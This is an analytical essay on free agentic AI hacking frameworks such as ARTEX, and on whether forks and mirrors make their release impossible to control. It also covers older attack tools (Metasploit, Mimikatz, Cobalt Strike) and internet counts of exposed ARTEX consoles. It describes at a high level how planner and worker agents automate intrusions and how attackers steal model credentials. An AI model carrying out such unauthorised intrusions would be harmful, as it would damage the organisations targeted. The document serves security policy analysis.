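# Can open release of AI hacking tools be controlled, and what do forks change about who can attack?

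## What is released, who could hold it back, and the argument from forks

An agentic offensive framework is a program that directs AI agents through the stages of breaking into a computer network. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps. By late 2026 anyone could download several of these frameworks for free, including ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. The developers of ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI offered them for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. Security specialists call such software dual-use because the same code serves both defence and attack, and it runs equally well without the owner's permission.

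The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reported that various intruders had used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, semiconductors and other industries around the world. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reported that the agency had responded to numerous incidents involving such frameworks in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. By then the developer of ARTEX and the owner of CyberStrikeAI had withdrawn their original code, but copies of both remained online. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can control who uses such a capability once it is public, and whether holding it back beforehand works any better. It is also unclear how much the public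 tools and their copies add to what attackers could already do, a question that people who argue about the other two often skip.

The terminology is not yet settled. The phrase "agentic offensive frameworks" appears in the title of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, and CISA used it a month later. In late 2026, US agencies also use "super intelligence (SI) agent" to mean an AI agent.

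### The parts of a framework

ARTEX is a fair example of the general layout. A developer with the pseudonym Autumn-27 published it in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the security research group of the equipment maker Cisco, describes how it works. An operator gives the framework a target and an objective. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and the framework records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph. The operator has little to do after that. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), published by the news site Axios, explains that the agents change tactics when an approach fails and can work around the clock. The operator runs all this from a web console hosted on their own server.

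ARTEX contains no AI model. The user picks an outside model for it to call, and the FBI's list of options includes Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi. Autumn-27 therefore released one of four components.

| Part | What it does | What a new user must obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating code | Splits the objective into tasks, assigns them to agents, keeps the records | Nothing beyond a copy |
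| AI model | Chooses each next step and writes the commands | An account with a provider, or a downloaded model and the hardware to run it |
| Security tools | Scan networks and test for known weaknesses | Mostly free copies; some outside services need an account |
| Servers | Run the framework and its console, and send out the traffic | Machines to rent, own or hijack |

The model row covers two kinds of model. Users reach a hosted model through its provider's servers, where the provider can refuse requests or close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own machines. The parameter file can be copied as freely as the framework, but each user still needs computing power to run the model, and a large model needs a lot.

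Sabin reports that Amazon found intruders using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models, then running further attacks with the stolen access. These thefts are decent evidence that access to a model constrains attackers, since people seldom steal what they can copy for free. They are equally good evidence that a determined attacker can get around that constraint.

Internet scans can find some of the servers running these tools. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, a post for the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 1,465 machines with ARTEX consoles visible from the open internet in early November, and Cisco Talos found more than 700 reachable copies of PentAGI. Somebody had to rent, own or break into each of those machines, and whoever runs the data centre could in principle switch it off. The figures are a poor count of attackers, because legitimate testers also run consoles and the FBI expects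 many more installations behind firewalls, where scans can't detect them.

### Forks, mirrors and licences

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. A fork is a copy of a project's code that someone else can keep, change and publish. According to GitHub's *About forks*, users can fork any public repository, and the fork is a complete repository with the name of the original, or "upstream", project below its title. A mirror is an unchanged copy at another address, and GitHub's *Duplicating a repository* gives instructions for making one. A mirror is harder to find and count than a fork because it isn't part of the original project's network of forks. People can also keep copies on their own disks, where nobody else can see them.

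When an owner deletes a private repository, GitHub also deletes its private forks, as GitHub's *Forks* explains. When an owner deletes a public repository, the oldest active public fork becomes the new upstream and the remaining forks attach to it, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*. If the owner makes a public repository private instead, its public forks stay public and split off into their own network. GitHub does this so that people working on forks can continue without interruption. The policy is sensible for ordinary software, because an owner who loses interest should not be able to wreck other people's work. But it also means that an author who regrets publishing an attack tool can delete only their own copy.

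An author who makes a GitHub repository public grants every other user a licence to view it and copy it through the site, under terms of service that took effect on 27 April 2026. That licence ends when the author removes the code, "unless other Users have forked it".

Many authors add an open-source licence, which also grants rights outside GitHub. The usual standard for these licences is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). To meet it, a licence must let anyone pass the software on, change it and distribute the changed version. It may not exclude any person, group or field of use, and everyone who later receives a copy must get the same rights without needing further permission. A licence "for defenders only" is therefore not an open-source licence. An open-source licence also cannot impose export restrictions, although an author may warn users that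 such laws exist.

An author could choose a stricter licence and give up the open-source label, but this would probably achieve little. CyberStrikeAI's front page carried a notice restricting its use to systems that users own or have explicit authorisation to test, and according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), this did little to stop attackers. A software licence will not deter someone who is already willing to commit a crime, and an author who wanted to sue would first have to identify the intruder.

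### The argument from forks

From facts like these it is a short way to the conclusion that restricting attack tools is a waste of effort. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Copying published code costs nothing.
2. Someone will keep copies up, whatever the author later wants.
3. Other people can improve the copies, so the tool does not depend on its author.
4. So nobody controls the use of the tool after release.
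5. So gatekeeping is pointless, and only deprives defenders.

A gate, here and below, is any point at which someone can decide who gets a capability.

Copying is plainly free, and there is good evidence that someone will keep copies up, at least for tools that have drawn attention. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (2026), published by the news site 404 Media, Cox spoke to several people who were distributing ARTEX after Autumn-27 had taken it down. Cox's newsletter of the same day is titled *I'm not going to remove the repository* (2026), and one person who refuses in this way is enough to keep a tool available. CyberStrikeAI had over 1,300 forks before its owner, the Chinese security company ThreatBook, removed it, and erasing it would mean persuading or compelling the holder of every fork and everyone with a private copy. Copies are less likely to stay up if hardly anyone has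 noticed the tool. An author who has second thoughts in the first few days, before the forks begin, may well succeed in withdrawing it.

Open-source licences permit strangers to improve the code, and some have the skill. Whether they actually do so varies from project to project, and ThreatBook told users to question the safety and reliability of any fork they came across.

If all three premises hold, they establish that nobody can undo a release. The record of ARTEX is consistent with this. According to the FBI, forks, localised variants, archived copies and a paid edition kept it in circulation after its developer made the repository unavailable on 8 October 2026.

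Step 4 goes further by making a claim about using the code. An operator also needs a model and a server to use a framework, and a fork provides neither. If a model provider closes an account, it stops the operator of a fork just as it would stop the operator of the original. Providers may turn out to be bad at this, but counting forks can't establish that in advance.

The problem with step 5 is that every premise describes events after publication, and nobody can fork code that its author has never released. If anything, the premises make the decision to release more important, because an author who withholds a tool can still publish it later but cannot undo publication.

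A supporter of the argument can repair it by adding the premise that if one author holds back, another will soon publish something equivalent. This premise has some support. CISA names five frameworks in a single sentence, and any competent programmer can get the ingredients, which are models and mostly free security tools. If the premise is true, withholding a tool delays access to that kind of tool, and the value of the delay depends on its length and on what defenders do in the meantime. But the premise is about rival developers, so forks are no evidence for it, and it could be true of some kinds of tools and false of others.

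Another objection to gatekeeping is that it "only deprives defenders". *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviews 15 research prototypes that used language models for attacks. The developers of ten had published their code or other materials. The most common justification for the research, given in 60% of cases, was that defenders must prepare for attackers who have the same technology. One group added that other scientists cannot reproduce work whose code is secret, while another withheld its code because it judged that publication would do more harm than good. Happe and Cito side with openness. They quote with approval an older argument that restrictions may hurt honest users more than criminals, since criminals can buy an equivalent on black markets that law-abiding people avoid.

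This argument is serious, but it has two gaps. It depends on an equivalent tool being for sale, which was a safer assumption for ordinary scanners than for the first program to automate a whole intrusion. It also treats restriction as all or nothing, when an author can supply defenders and turn others away. To address the growing autonomy of such tools, the review also recommends safeguards such as human approval of risky steps, instead of secrecy. These safeguards help honest users avoid accidents but do little against hostile ones, because anyone who may change the code may also remove them.

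### The gates, in order

Between a developer's first working version and an attack on somebody's network there are five places where someone could say no.

1. **The author, before release.** The author can publish, keep the tool private, or offer vetted access, which means giving a capability only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Sellers of commercial attack software such as Cobalt Strike, a program for simulating intruders, often run a background check on buyers, as Happe notes. No other gate comes before the first public copy.
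2. **The code host.** GitHub reserves the right to remove material that breaks the law or its own policies. That includes forks, so the company can act against copies that the author cannot touch. Its power stops at the edge of its own site.
3. **The model provider.** The provider of a hosted model can refuse a request or close an account, whichever copy of the framework the request came from. Since the user of a framework chooses the model, one strict provider may only send attackers to a laxer one. A developer that releases open weights gives up this gate for that model.
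4. **The server host.** A company that rents out machines can shut down one that runs a console or sends out attacks, provided that it finds out. The operator can then move elsewhere, at some cost in time and money.
5. **The law.** Legislators can restrict the publication or export of attack code, and prosecutors can pursue the people who use it. Both depend on knowing who the person is and on having jurisdiction over them.

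A tool's author decides once whether to publish it and cannot reverse a wrong decision to publish. Model providers and server hosts decide whether to allow each account, so they can correct a mistake the next day, but they have to keep making the right decisions for as long as the code circulates.

### Who can attack

An attacker needs enough of at least five things: skill, time, money, access to a model, and willingness to take legal risk. The claim that free frameworks let more people attack does not separate these requirements. Lowering one creates new attackers only among people who already meet the others.

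Most of the official concern is about skill. The FBI writes that ARTEX enables people with minimal expertise to carry out sophisticated campaigns, and Cisco Talos likewise sees a lower skill threshold. CISA's view is that the frameworks change neither the techniques attackers use nor the vulnerabilities they target. These views can both be true, since the frameworks could let new people use existing techniques. The FBI's claim is harder to establish than CISA's, because testing it would require comparing beginners who have the framework with beginners who have only the older tools, and reports of successful intrusions cannot provide that comparison.

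The evidence on **time** is firmer. Some intrusions with ARTEX went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to the FBI, and small groups can now run several campaigns at once. Even if this adds no new attackers, it lets each existing attacker reach more victims, which may be just as bad for victims as having more attackers.

Attackers need less money than they did because the framework is free, but they still need a model and servers. Access to a model is a separate requirement, since a provider can refuse a customer who can pay. Stolen credentials meet both needs, which probably explains their appeal.

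**Willingness to take legal risk** gets the least discussion. Professional penetration testers have the skill to rob companies, but nearly all choose not to, and a free download gives them no new reason to start. The frameworks may raise the legal risk a little, because the FBI describes the traffic from ARTEX as noisy and likely to set off alerts, although an attacker who finishes within hours may not care.

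With a fork, people can still use the tool to attack with less skill and time after its author changes their mind about releasing it. They still have to supply their own model account and server, and they face the same legal risk.

One of two recurring counterarguments to the argument from forks is that access controls can still keep some attackers out. Developers can vet users before release, and companies that supply models and servers can refuse attackers afterwards, because a copy of the code is not a working attack system. How much this achieves depends on how easily an attacker turned away by one supplier can find another.

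The argument from low marginal uplift is about how much a release improves an attacker's results over the best alternative they already had. If the frameworks only speed up familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, as CISA's statement suggests, the improvement may be small for attackers who were already competent.

The first view implies that a gate can work and is worth building, while the second implies that it may not matter whether the gate works, because the people it keeps out would do nearly as well with what they already have. A person can hold both views only by saying which attackers each applies to. A gate might be worth having against beginners, who gain a lot from a framework, but worth very little against an experienced crew that had its own tools before ARTEX existed.

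## Metasploit, Mimikatz and Cobalt Strike: attack tools before AI

Security specialists argued about releasing attack tools long before AI agents existed, and much of the evidence comes from three older programs. Anyone could download Metasploit and Mimikatz. Cobalt Strike's makers sold it only to customers they had screened, so its history is a test of vetted access.

### How attackers came to use them

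Metasploit, which HD Moore started in 2003, is a framework for writing and running exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a particular flaw, and testers run it to learn whether a machine has that flaw. The security company Rapid7 now owns Metasploit. Recorded Future, a company that tracks attackers' servers, reports in its *2025 Year in Review* (2026) that Rapid7 gives the framework away under an open-source licence and sells an extended version. Attackers could download the free version like anyone else.

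Mimikatz, written by the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, extracts passwords and other login credentials from a Windows computer, which helps someone who controls one machine move on to the next. Delpy made the code public after "clandestine services" stole it at a conference in Russia, according to a December 2019 blog post, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*. The post argues for open release, and the story suits its argument, since secrecy could no longer keep the tool from at least one hostile government. But publication also made Mimikatz available to everyone else. State-backed intruders began using it almost immediately, according to IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, an essay by Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's attack simulations.

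Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the software company Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Security testers use it after breaking into a machine. They install a small program there and direct it from another computer, called a command-and-control server. The sellers turned some buyers away, and the rest had to comply with export controls.

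Criminals have downloaded pirated copies of Cobalt Strike from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, according to the UK's National Crime Agency, which adds that the training guides and videos made for paying customers also helped unskilled criminals. Many of these copies were "cracked", meaning altered to work without a valid licence. The source code also leaked. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) linked cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries, and to groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran. Microsoft described elsewhere how attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its IT system.

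Screening did not make Cobalt Strike rare among attackers. TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reported that researchers counted 1,441 command-and-control servers running Cobalt Strike in 2020 and 1,122 running Metasploit, a free rival. In 2025 Cobalt Strike accounted for about half of the servers that Recorded Future linked to tools of this type, and Metasploit for a little over a tenth. These counts include legitimate testers, and Cobalt Strike may just be the better product for long intrusions, so they can't show how far it would have spread as a free download.

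Every Cobalt Strike customer received a complete working program, so one stolen copy could supply any number of criminals. Two other closed commercial tools, Brute Ratel and Venom, also leaked and circulated on criminal forums.

This record is biased, though, because outsiders can study only the tools that got out. According to *Misconceptions*, most professional attack teams try to keep their own tools private, because a tool stays useful for longer if defenders have never seen it. Employers sometimes stop a release too. A case study from Santa Clara University describes Meatpistol, a tool that cut the time to produce new malicious code from days to seconds. Its developers worked at the software company Salesforce and planned to publish the code after a conference talk, but an executive told them not to. Nobody knows how many tools have stayed private, so the famous leaks are a poor guide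 to how often secrecy fails.

### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

An argument over the free release of attack tools flared up on Twitter in late 2019. Caudill (2020) wrote in *Utilitarian Nightmare* that it had largely died down by 4 January 2020. Andrew Thompson, who worked for FireEye's Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, had set much of it off. He wrote that there was "no viable justification" for publishing attack tools on the open internet. Thompson objected to making the tools available to everyone, not to the tools themselves. In a passage quoted by Miessler in *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, he accepts that they help professional testers to serve security.

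Thompson's main argument was that public tools save attackers money. Attackers, like defenders, have limited money and staff. If they have to write their own tools, they pay for the work, and they pay again when defenders learn to recognise those tools. A public tool costs them nothing, and they can throw it away after use. Its use is also deniable, since anyone might have been running it. In *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post defending Thompson, daniel-infosec added that attackers cannot spend on attacks what they spend on development. Thompson was less definite about the remedy. He wanted restrictions, either voluntary or imposed by regulation, and daniel-infosec stressed that these might apply to only some classes of tool.

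His opponents replied that defenders learn from the same tools, that attackers have other sources, and that secrecy favours people with money and connections. They also cited the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike as proof that restriction fails. Both camps argued mostly from experience.

### Litvak's map of who used what

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli company Intezer, tried to collect data on attackers' reuse of open-source code. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) covers dozens of open-source attack libraries, which are components that programmers build into larger programs. Litvak compiled them in many different ways to learn what machine code each produces, then searched Intezer's malware database for the same patterns. This method shows reuse even where attackers have deleted the names and messages that would reveal it.

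The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) reports that he checked 80 such projects against thousands of samples already attributed to particular groups, and added 29 script-based tools from security companies' published reports. That makes 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129, and neither outlet explains the difference.

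Litvak found public tools in use at every level, from petty criminals to governments. The most popular were libraries for hiding code inside another program's memory and tools for controlling a computer remotely. Among tools for moving from machine to machine, Mimikatz dominated. He sorted the attackers by how they used the code:

- The weakest groups copied and pasted code that they barely understood, and often forgot to remove incriminating traces.
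- More capable groups, mostly criminal, customised the public tools and built them into their own.
- The most sophisticated, many of them state-backed, made sparing and deliberate use of public code. Turla, a group that researchers tie to the Russian state, had used Metasploit for its initial break-ins for two years, so that a failed attempt left nothing behind except traces of a generic tool.

In *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, Litvak (2020) also studied thousands of company reports going back to 2015 and found that references to open-source attack tools were rising steadily. This is weaker evidence than the code matching, because analysts may also have become better at naming the tools they saw. Neither study measures harm. Litvak's map shows that attackers adopted public tools, but not which attacks would have failed without them.

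### The replies, tested

There is evidence that defenders learn from public tools. Mimikatz made a class of credential theft widely known, and many security products now counter it. Litvak's own method depends on public source code, and in June 2020 Intezer used it to find samples from the North Korean group Lazarus that almost no security product had detected. But Turla's habits show that public code can make an intruder easier to detect but harder to identify.

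The larger difficulty is that the knowledge helps only organisations able to act on it. A group called the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and in 2017 criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack. *Misconceptions* counts the leak as a gain for security because Microsoft fixed the flaws and alert organisations installed the fix in time. WannaCry spread among organisations that had not installed it. According to daniel-infosec, the vast majority of companies can barely manage basic security, but he bases this only on his professional experience and asks for a survey. Litvak told The Daily Swig that he had no hard data on the benefits of open tools either, and he doubted the value of publishing complete remote-control frameworks because they contain everything an intruder needs.

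The claim that attackers have other sources holds for only some tools. Litvak found that attackers rarely used public programs for stealing credentials in bulk, and he thought this was because underground forums sold better ones. Restricting publication of those programs would have achieved very little. In most other categories attackers did rely on public code, and Litvak's explanation, like the one Thompson would give, is that it saves scarce resources. He also found that they rarely adopted tools that took deep understanding to use, however powerful the tools were. A bit of difficulty would not deter attackers who could easily build or buy an equivalent of anything. Free release therefore probably did save attackers money, but nobody has measured how much or what they did with it.

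*Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), a debate outline, argues that secrecy favours the well funded because poorer newcomers learn the trade and prove their skill through shared code. Thompson's defender more or less concedes this. He compares security testing to medicine, where the public accepts that only qualified people may prescribe certain drugs. The analogy needs a licensing body, but security testing had none, so in practice each seller set its own rules. Cobalt Strike's former owners restricted cybersecurity vendors from buying it, according to a critic quoted in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024), even though those vendors write the software that is supposed to detect it. As a result, some of them could not buy a genuine copy while criminals were running cracked ones.

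A few researchers looked for a compromise. Litvak suggested that authors make their tools harder to use, or plant odd values in the code that defenders can search for, as Delpy had done in Mimikatz. In Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, the security company Endgame described publishing a defence alongside each attack technique and consulting people with no stake in the release. These measures leave the tool available to everyone, but they give defenders some initial help against it.

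### Action against the cracked copies

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about cyber threats, to disrupt the servers behind cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. They could then notify internet providers and national computer emergency teams, who would take the servers offline and cut the criminals' connection to infected computers. The case included copyright claims because the cracked copies misused both Fortra's and Microsoft's code.

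Screening did not keep Cobalt Strike from criminals, but the restrictive licence allowed its owner to take legal action years later. The author of an open-source tool cannot take such action against people who copy it.

Police followed in the last week of June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led after more than two and a half years of preparation. The agency and its partners acted against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 of those instances (86%) were offline by the end of the week. That is a high rate for an operation that relied partly on notices asking providers to act. But the agency announced no arrests, and the operators could rent new machines.

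In March 2025 Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 internet domains. On average an illicit server now lasted less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra measured all this itself, did not explain how, and has an interest in the result. Outside counts by Recorded Future and by the British security company Bridewell, in its *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), show a smaller decline.

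| Who counted | What they counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Fortra | Unauthorised copies seen in use | Down 80% in two years, to March 2025 |
| Bridewell | Cobalt Strike servers found during the year | From over 6,000 in 2024 to 3,944 in 2025 |
| Recorded Future | Cobalt Strike's share of servers running attack tools | From about two-thirds in 2024 to about half in 2025 |

The figures measure different things over different periods, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Fortra counted only illicit copies, and much of the fall may have come before 2024. Still, the outside evidence is weaker than it looks. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's lower share partly to the number of rival tools it now tracks, and describes the decline in Cobalt Strike detections as slight. Bridewell's total implies a fall of at least 34%, but elsewhere the same report lists more than 6,000 Cobalt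 Strike addresses in 2025 as well, which would mean no clear fall. Illicit use probably did go down, but the 80% figure is best read as one company's estimate.

Some attackers may have moved to free substitutes. The best known is Sliver, an open-source framework that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike. Bridewell names the ransomware groups Nitrogen and HellCat among its users. Sliver's share of the attack-tool servers Bridewell found rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025, mostly because the total fell from over 15,000 to 10,272. The number of Sliver servers rose only from roughly 2,250 to 2,381, while Cobalt Strike lost more than 2,000, so these figures show little sign of a migration. In Recorded Future's ranking, Sliver lost fifth place to a tool called RedGuard.

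A newer framework, AdaptixC2, is perhaps a better candidate. Bridewell began tracking it in 2025, and by the last three months of that year was finding more of it than of Brute Ratel. Its users included the ransomware groups Akira and Fog. The numbers were still small, at 93 servers in December. Attackers did use free substitutes, but nobody has shown that most of the displaced Cobalt Strike users switched to them. Server counts can't show this because they don't track individual groups from one tool to the next.

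### What carries over to AI frameworks

Attackers will probably use the current AI frameworks, or their descendants, for years. After the court order and the police operation, Recorded Future (2026) still listed Cobalt Strike among the tools most often linked to activity following a break-in during the first half of 2026. Given this history, selling a framework only to vetted customers would probably not contain it for long either if each received a full copy.

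A cracked copy of Cobalt Strike kept working whatever Fortra did, but the provider of a hosted AI model can cut off a stolen account. The failure of Cobalt Strike's screening is therefore weak evidence about hosted models, though it is a much closer parallel for open-weight models.

Litvak's advice to make tools difficult to use has probably held up worst. To the extent that it worked, it did so because attackers had to understand a tool before they could use it, and an AI agent can supply much of that understanding. Fussell argues that new techniques used to spread slowly because less experienced attackers had to study them, set up a lab and fix their mistakes, and that defenders used this time to prepare. He thinks models trained on public research are now removing the delay, and he expects serious researchers to retreat into private groups as a result. This is an experienced practitioner's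 judgement, and he gives no measurements to support it.

Defenders may also learn less from the published code of an AI framework than they did from older tools. Litvak could match public libraries against malware because attackers had built those libraries into files that ended up on victims' machines. A framework such as ARTEX stays on the operator's server, and only commands and ordinary security tools reach the victim's machine. The source code helps researchers recognise consoles on the internet and anticipate how the agents behave, but it gives them fewer files to search for.

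Takedowns should carry over better to AI frameworks. Hosting companies removed most of the servers that police reported in 2024, and they could do the same for servers running an AI framework, with or without a copyright claim. But their cooperation is uneven. Three Chinese cloud companies hosted 37% of the Cobalt Strike servers that Bridewell found in 2025, and Bridewell suspects that attackers find it easier to keep operating there. Even a takedown that is quick for Cobalt Strike, within a week of detection, is far too slow to stop an intrusion that takes three hours.

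## ARTEX: what happened after its author withdrew it

Anyone could download ARTEX before its author tried to withdraw it, whereas the product whose illicit copies Microsoft, Fortra and the police pursued had always been restricted. Internet scans recorded what happened in the seven weeks after the attempted withdrawal.

### Ten weeks on GitHub

The FBI says ARTEX came out in July 2026, while Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, gives August, although the article reports on the FBI's own notice. July is more likely. The FBI estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars (public bookmarks by GitHub users) within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended with its removal on 8 October, it came out around 30 July, and a reporter could easily have dated it from August, when people began to notice it.

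Intruders were using ARTEX by August at the latest, so there was hardly any time when the tool was public and harmless. Evidence of the misuse came out later. By 8 October, security companies had tied ARTEX to intrusions by government-aligned groups, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), and the FBI writes that the removal followed such reports. This delay is a problem for any author who plans to publish code and withdraw it if criminals use it, because people keep making copies during the weeks between the first misuse and proof of it.

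Autumn-27 explained the decision in a GitHub statement, which Cox quotes. The author reported learning that malicious actors were using ARTEX for attacks, denied any association with them, and called such use "entirely counter to my original intent". ARTEX would become closed source, and Autumn-27 would stop updating it. Closed source means that a developer keeps the code private and gives users, at most, a finished program. Autumn-27 could still improve ARTEX privately, because the promise to stop updates may cover only the public version.

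The FBI and The Hacker News both date the repository's removal to 8 October, the same day as the statement, so any gap between the two was probably only hours. Greig writes that the developer "eventually" removed it, which suggests a longer delay.

### The translation and the paid edition

An English translation of ARTEX appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, the translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, The Hacker News reports. It gained about 390 stars a day, compared with fewer than 30 a day for the original. Other people, including those Cox interviewed, kept copies of the original online.

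Neither the FBI nor The Hacker News names the seller of the paid edition, ARTEX PRO. The FBI calls it a commercial version of ARTEX, while The Hacker News lists ARTEX-Pro among the renamed forks. Both descriptions could be right, since a person who forks a program may also sell it. ARTEX PRO may be the closed-source model that Autumn-27 had just announced. If so, the author no longer supplies everybody and could screen customers, as the makers of Cobalt Strike did. If the seller is someone else, that person is making money from code that its author wanted to withdraw, and nothing is publicly known about whom they will sell to.

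### Counting the consoles

Stars and forks measure interest, since a fork takes one click and many people who make one never run the program. Consoles come closer to measuring use because somebody has to set up a server to run one.

The fullest count comes from Intezer, where Litvak had earlier mapped attackers' use of open-source code. Its researchers searched data from Validin, a service that crawls the internet and records what each address displays. Every build of ARTEX has the same favicon (the small icon on a browser tab), as do the English translation and the renamed forks, so one search can find them all. According to The Hacker News, Intezer found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November 2026, of which 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. New consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal, and about 4,200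 consoles were online during the final week of the data.

The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and 1,458 consoles lasted 30 days or more. These figures understate how long consoles typically lasted, because the data stop on 24 November and only consoles that appeared by about 25 October could be observed for 30 days. At the weekly rates Intezer found, roughly 3,000 to 4,000 consoles had appeared by then, so between a third and a half of those lasted at least 30 days. Many people evidently tried ARTEX for a few days and gave up, but a good number kept it running.

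Censys found far fewer, with 1,465 machines showing exposed consoles in early November. The FBI's figure for the same period is over 1,600. Greig attributes that figure to Censys too, so it may come from a later scan. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Censys also counted more than 800 distinct deployments that anyone could open without a password. This number could be lower because one deployment can be reachable at several addresses, because it excludes consoles with a login, or both.

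The Censys and Intezer totals differ mostly because Censys counted machines reachable at about the same time, whereas Intezer counted every address where a console had appeared over almost six months. After the removal, about 160 new consoles appeared each day. If each lasted the median 8 days, about 1,300 would be reachable at any moment, which is close to the Censys figure. Long-lived consoles would raise that number somewhat.

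A third count comes from the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation, which has begun scanning every day for 15 AI attack frameworks, according to its *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026). *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it found about 4,200 exposed instances. This total matches Intezer's but doesn't confirm it, because Intezer counted only ARTEX consoles, while Shadowserver counted every framework it looks for. Shadowserver must therefore have seen fewer ARTEX consoles than Intezer did, perhaps because a daily scan misses machines that were online earlier in the week.

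| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intezer | Every address where an ARTEX console appeared | 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Intezer | ARTEX consoles online during one week | Week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Censys | Machines with an exposed ARTEX console | Early November | 1,465 |
| Censys | Distinct ARTEX deployments open without a password | Early November | More than 800 |
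| Shadowserver | Exposed instances of 15 frameworks | Late November | About 4,200 |

An outsider who finds one of the consoles without a password may be able to start attacks from it, using a server that someone else set up and quite possibly a model account that someone else pays for, neither of which comes with a fork. Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, could not explain why hundreds of operators had left their consoles exposed, since ARTEX does not need to be reachable from the internet, but the most likely reason is carelessness.

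None of these numbers is a count of attackers, because many of the consoles belong to testers and, as The Hacker News adds, researchers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the instances Censys found were used alongside other malicious tools. This suggests hostile use but doesn't prove it, because testers also keep attack tools on their servers. Attackers may also run some of the remaining instances and keep their other tools on a different machine.

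Intezer's total also counts addresses, so it can count one operator several times. An operator who moved to a new server every eight days from the removal until the end of the data would appear as about six consoles. The total could also be too low, because the search misses consoles behind a firewall and would miss a fork whose maker changed the icon. Both errors are hard to estimate.

### Did the removal cause the growth?

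The Hacker News fairly describes the removal as meant to slow ARTEX down, but its claim that "the opposite happened" goes beyond the evidence.

The counts show that the removal failed to stop ARTEX from spreading. Researchers' consoles and repeated addresses could not plausibly account for all of the thousand new consoles counted each week. But to conclude that the removal sped up the spread, we would need to know how many consoles would have appeared if Autumn-27 had left the code in place. The number was already rising, and two other events in the same weeks would have made it rise faster.

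Intezer's totals imply that 831 consoles had appeared before the removal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in July and August, or at most about 90 in total. Over 740 must therefore have appeared between 1 September and 7 October, an average of about 140 a week. So the weekly rate had already risen at least fourteenfold before the removal, and it rose about eightfold again afterwards.

The existing trend alone could explain a rate of 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week. Suppose that 10 appeared in the last week of August and that the number doubled every week. About 800 would then have appeared between the start of September and 8 October, which is close to what Intezer found, and the weekly number would have passed 1,000 in the middle of October even without the removal. This is arithmetic on totals, not a measured curve, and the real increase may have been much more uneven. Continued doubling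 would also have produced tens of thousands of new consoles a week by late November, whereas the actual rate levelled off. This is only weak evidence that the removal slowed ARTEX down, since growth of this kind always levels off eventually.

By the same arithmetic, there were fewer than 90 consoles at the end of August, and perhaps far fewer. Removing the code then might have kept ARTEX obscure, but intruders who already had it could have kept using it. Autumn-27 would also have had to act before most of the evidence of misuse was public.

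Security companies and governments wrote extensively about ARTEX after its author withdrew it. On 21 October, Microsoft described its use in a major intrusion. Google published on 30 October, Censys on 5 November, and the FBI and Amazon on 13 November. By December the name had become a synonym for AI hacking tools in general, according to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). More people learned from these warnings that the tool existed, including researchers who would then want a copy to study.

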